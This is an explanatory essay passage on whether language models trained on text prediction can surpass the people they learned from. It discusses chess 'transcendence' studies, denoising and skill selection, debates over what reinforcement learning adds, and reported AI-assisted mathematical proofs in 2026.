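One such pattern is how authors write wise characters. A novelist can make a detective look brilliant by choosing the culprit first and planting the clues afterwards, but can't find the cause of Alzheimer's this way. If the model treats the imagined person as such a character, it will produce an impressive speech with no more insight than a novelist has.

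The model could instead extrapolate from how people's work changes as they improve. Suppose beginners get 20% of long additions wrong, bookkeepers 5% and accountants 1%. Extending this trend leads to someone who makes no errors. Each sum has only one correct answer, so the data determine what that person would write.

Trends in understanding are much harder to extend. In the 1840s, most doctors blamed cholera on bad air. A model trained on their writing might have predicted that a wiser doctor would measure bad air more carefully. The physician John Snow argued in 1849 that contaminated water spread the disease, but few colleagues accepted this at first.

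Sutskever's suggestion is therefore most plausible when a wiser person would do what able people already do, but with fewer mistakes. Chess is a good test of this because ratings measure players' ability, so nobody has to judge what counts as wisdom.

### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small transformers to predict the next character in transcripts of online chess games. They trained each model only on games by players below a certain rating. The researchers gave the models no board, rules or rating information, then measured the models' strength in games against the chess program Stockfish at three of its settings.

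The model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500, and the one trained on players up to 1300 reached about 1500. Under the usual formula, a player with a 450-point lead should score about 93% against the weaker player. The researchers call this result transcendence, meaning that a model outperforms every expert who produced its training data.

It happened only when they changed how the program sampled moves. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the program draws tokens according to the model's probabilities, and near zero it almost always picks the most likely token. The best results came at a temperature of 0.001.

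Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a perfect predictor can't outperform the best contributor to its training data without such a change. Suppose three players find the best move in 60%, 50% and 40% of positions, and each contributes a third of the training data for every position. A perfect predictor that samples at a temperature of 1 will find the best move 50% of the time, the average of the three. This average can't exceed the best player's rate, so the imitation objection provably holds in this setting.

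But it is also a theorem that sampling at a low enough temperature outperforms the best player exactly when the predictor's top choice does. The top choice always does if the data come from one expert who usually gives the best answer but sometimes answers at random. It also does if several experts are each perfect on one kind of question and guess at random on the rest, provided the test includes at least two of those kinds.

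These proofs assume unlimited data, a learner that can represent any set of probabilities, and test questions of a kind that the training data cover. The last assumption fails in real chess because most positions after about move 15 are new, so the trained models must have generalized from similar positions.

Low temperature helped because weak players blunder in different ways. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.001, the first model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Its average estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per move, mostly because of much better moves in a few positions.

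The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that moves varied less in this dataset, and suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of 1500- and 2000-rated players. Removing random errors leaves the model with what the players have in common, including any gaps in understanding they all share.

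A rating of 1500 is also far below expert level. The researchers say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Choosing a predictor's top answer works like a vote among the people who wrote its training text. Suppose 100 web pages give the year a bridge opened, and only 20 are right. The correct year still wins if no single wrong year appears on 20 or more of the other pages.

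| Year on the page | Pages, if errors are independent | Pages, if many copied one guidebook |
|---|---|---|
| 1874 (correct) | 20 | 20 |
| 1847 (a misprint) | 2 | 45 |
| Other years, at most 2 pages each | 78 | 35 |
| Chance of a correct answer at temperature 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of a correct answer near temperature 0 | 100% | 0% |

A perfect predictor gives 1874 a probability of 20% in both cases. If the errors are independent, the wrong answers are so scattered that 1874 is still the most likely answer by far. If the error is shared, the misprint is the most likely answer, and lowering the temperature toward zero removes the 20% chance of a correct answer.

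In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the first case on a larger scale. They built a network of facts about invented people and places, then created simulated experts with different versions of it. In one test, each expert had about 20% of the facts right and random errors in place of the rest. The researchers turned the experts' beliefs into millions of short paragraphs and trained GPT-2 on them. With 100 experts, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its top answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

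Abreu and colleagues call this skill denoising. They acknowledge that it often fails with real people, because people who don't know a subject tend to share the same misconceptions about it.

### Specialists and combined knowledge

A model can also outscore the people it learned from by relying on the right person for each question, which Abreu and colleagues call skill selection. Suppose a plumber and a lawyer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 50% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 70%. If each writes nine-tenths of the text about their own field and the other writes the rest, a perfect predictor will answer 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%, or 86%, of the questions correctly.

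This works even at a temperature of 1. The proof about chess players doesn't apply because it assumed that every player was equally likely to supply each move. But if the plumber and the lawyer wrote equally about both fields, the predictor's score would fall to 70%, no better than either of them.

In the experiment, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts, concentrated in a few of 5,000 subject areas. With enough experts, the trained model answered almost perfectly if they mostly wrote about what they knew. Its accuracy fell as they wrote more about other subjects. On the web, non-specialists write a great deal about popular subjects such as diets, so a model's top answer could easily be a common mistake. A prompt that resembles a medical journal may help, because specialists are more likely to have written such text.

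Both methods require someone in the training data to have given the right answer, but skill generalization, the remaining category, doesn't. For example, one expert might know that the mayor of a town is Tessa Vaud, and another that Tessa Vaud was born in Pell. Neither can say where the mayor was born, but a model that has learned both facts might be able to.

This was much harder. Abreu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on the separate facts, plus 80,000 examples in which one expert knew both parts. The model learned nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34% of questions that combined two experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut that didn't combine them. More varied wording raised the model's score to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate step, such as the mayor's name, it got over 60% right. Writing the step down splits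 the question into two easier ones, each of which some expert could answer.

Combining published facts can lead to discoveries. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while others linked Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder, to unusually thick blood. No paper had connected the two, and Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment. A model that has read every medical journal could in principle find many such connections. But Swanson had to recognize that these two facts were worth combining, whereas the experimenters told the model which facts to combine. Abreu and colleagues note that their categories don't cover the discovery of entirely new skills.

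### What reinforcement learning adds

When developers train a model with reinforcement learning on maths and programming, the model usually writes several attempts at each problem and a program checks them. A correct answer earns a reward even if no person would have written it, so the imitation objection no longer applies directly. The method needs a reliable check, which exists for a sum or a computer program but not for a theory of Alzheimer's.

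A similar use of reinforcement learning had already made game-playing programs far better than the best human players. Language models differ because they are first trained to predict text, so researchers have argued over whether reinforcement learning gives them new abilities or gets them to use ones they already have.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

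| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A per attempt | 1% | 60% |
| Chance of solving problem B per attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 1% | 30% |
| Average pass@256 | 92% | 50% |

The trained model looks thirty times better when each model gets one attempt, but it solves fewer problems than the base model when each gets 256. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and problems involving images. Within 128 attempts, the base version of a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of one set of maths problems than the trained version. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

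The researchers read one base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems, although lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. They also found that the base model gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes correct reasoning more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning.

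A smaller test supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved each one within 64 attempts. According to the paper, longer training can produce modest improvements in reasoning.

The evidence on the other side comes mainly from tasks that are rare in the original training text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 steps, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length improved the models' first attempts but not the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14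 steps, which the base model could solve occasionally, also led to more solutions of problems with 15 to 20 steps, which the base model had almost never solved.

That result suggests why both sides could be right. If the base model already solves a problem fairly often, it has little left to learn from it. If it never succeeds, every attempt earns zero reward and training has nothing to reinforce. Real gains come from problems between these extremes, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the current consensus the same way.

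Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines capability expansion as solving a problem that the base model couldn't solve with any number of attempts. Taken literally, this is nearly impossible, because a language model normally gives every token some probability and so would write any proof by chance if given unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues recognize this and rely on realistic numbers of attempts, up to about a thousand. If training raised the chance of success from 1 in 10³⁰ to 1 in 2, most people would say it had created the ability.

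If Yue and colleagues are right, more of what reasoning models can do comes from text prediction. Their result means that a base model can already produce good solutions but rarely does, which is what we would expect from the Alzheimer's example.

Reinforcement learning also gives a model much less information per token than next-token prediction does. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token offers about 3 bits late in ordinary training. A right-or-wrong verdict offers at most 1 bit for an entire attempt, or 0.0001 bits per token if the attempt is 10,000 tokens long. These are upper limits, and learning whether a proof works may be far more useful than learning which word someone wrote next. The article suggests that reinforcement learning makes models very capable in narrow areas, while prediction makes them capable across many.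 According to the article, learning from human text should slow down near the top of the human range, where there are no better techniques left to copy.

In a 2025 conversation with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said that the supply of training text is finite and doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main concern was that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practises for 100.

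In 2023 he had already expected that the path to human-level AI would combine prediction with other ideas, so this was only a partial reversal. But it weakens his earlier reply to Patel. Working out what a far wiser person would say is an extreme case of generalizing, so a model that generalizes poorly is unlikely to do it well.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026, AI systems produced proofs that the best mathematicians had sought for decades. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a roughly 50-year-old problem about networks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that this took under an hour, with 64 agents in parallel. The mathematician Thomas Bloom thought the proof could have been found in the 1980s, because it combined known tools with one small, counterintuitive step. He suspected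 that people had tried the obvious approach, seen it fail and moved on, while the system kept trying variations.

In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a larger result, a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Whether they can is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper, though Hansen thinks the code contains a solution.

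In October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that the time needed to solve certain logical formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables. The disproof would mean that faster methods exist, but not that they are fast enough to be practical, so it wouldn't make the hard formulas in the earlier argument about prediction easy.

The same month, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists accepted the proof in November, although its members didn't claim to understand it fully. The proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thought that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the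 1990s. He expected the other half of the problem, which has no such groundwork, to take much longer.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which he said he didn't yet fully understand. Two Hindustan Times articles differ on how far others have checked the proof. *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified it. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the proof's computer code correctly states the hypothesis, but quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as 98 or 99% certain that the proof is correct.

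These results are strong evidence that a system built on text prediction can give better-than-human answers. Bloom's and Witten's comments suggest that some of the results depended more on patience and existing methods than on new theory, but the best mathematicians had the same methods and still hadn't found the proofs.

The 2026 proofs can't show what prediction achieves on its own. Oxford AIGI describes o1, o3 and GPT-5 as pretrained models that OpenAI trained further with large amounts of reinforcement learning, and the systems behind the proofs very probably combine the two methods as well. Some of these systems also ran many agents at once, used software to reject faulty arguments, or had a mathematician choose the direction. Readers can't tell from a finished proof how much each of these contributed.

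A better test would give a base model the same problem, the same proof checker and a very large number of attempts. If each attempt had a one in a million chance of producing a valid proof, a million attempts would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one, and the checker would discard the failures. The model would then have gained the ability by learning to predict text, and reinforcement learning would mainly have reduced the number of attempts needed. If the chance were one in 10³⁰, no realistic number of attempts would be enough.

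That test will get harder to run because the web now contains the proofs, along with simpler versions of some of them. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the Oxford mathematician Ben Green obtained a shorter proof of one of OpenAI's October results through conversations with the company's Astra model, and claimed no human originality for it. A base model trained on next year's web will have to predict these pages too, so it will learn partly from proofs that no person had managed to find. That will make it harder to object that its training text contains hardly any superhuman answers.
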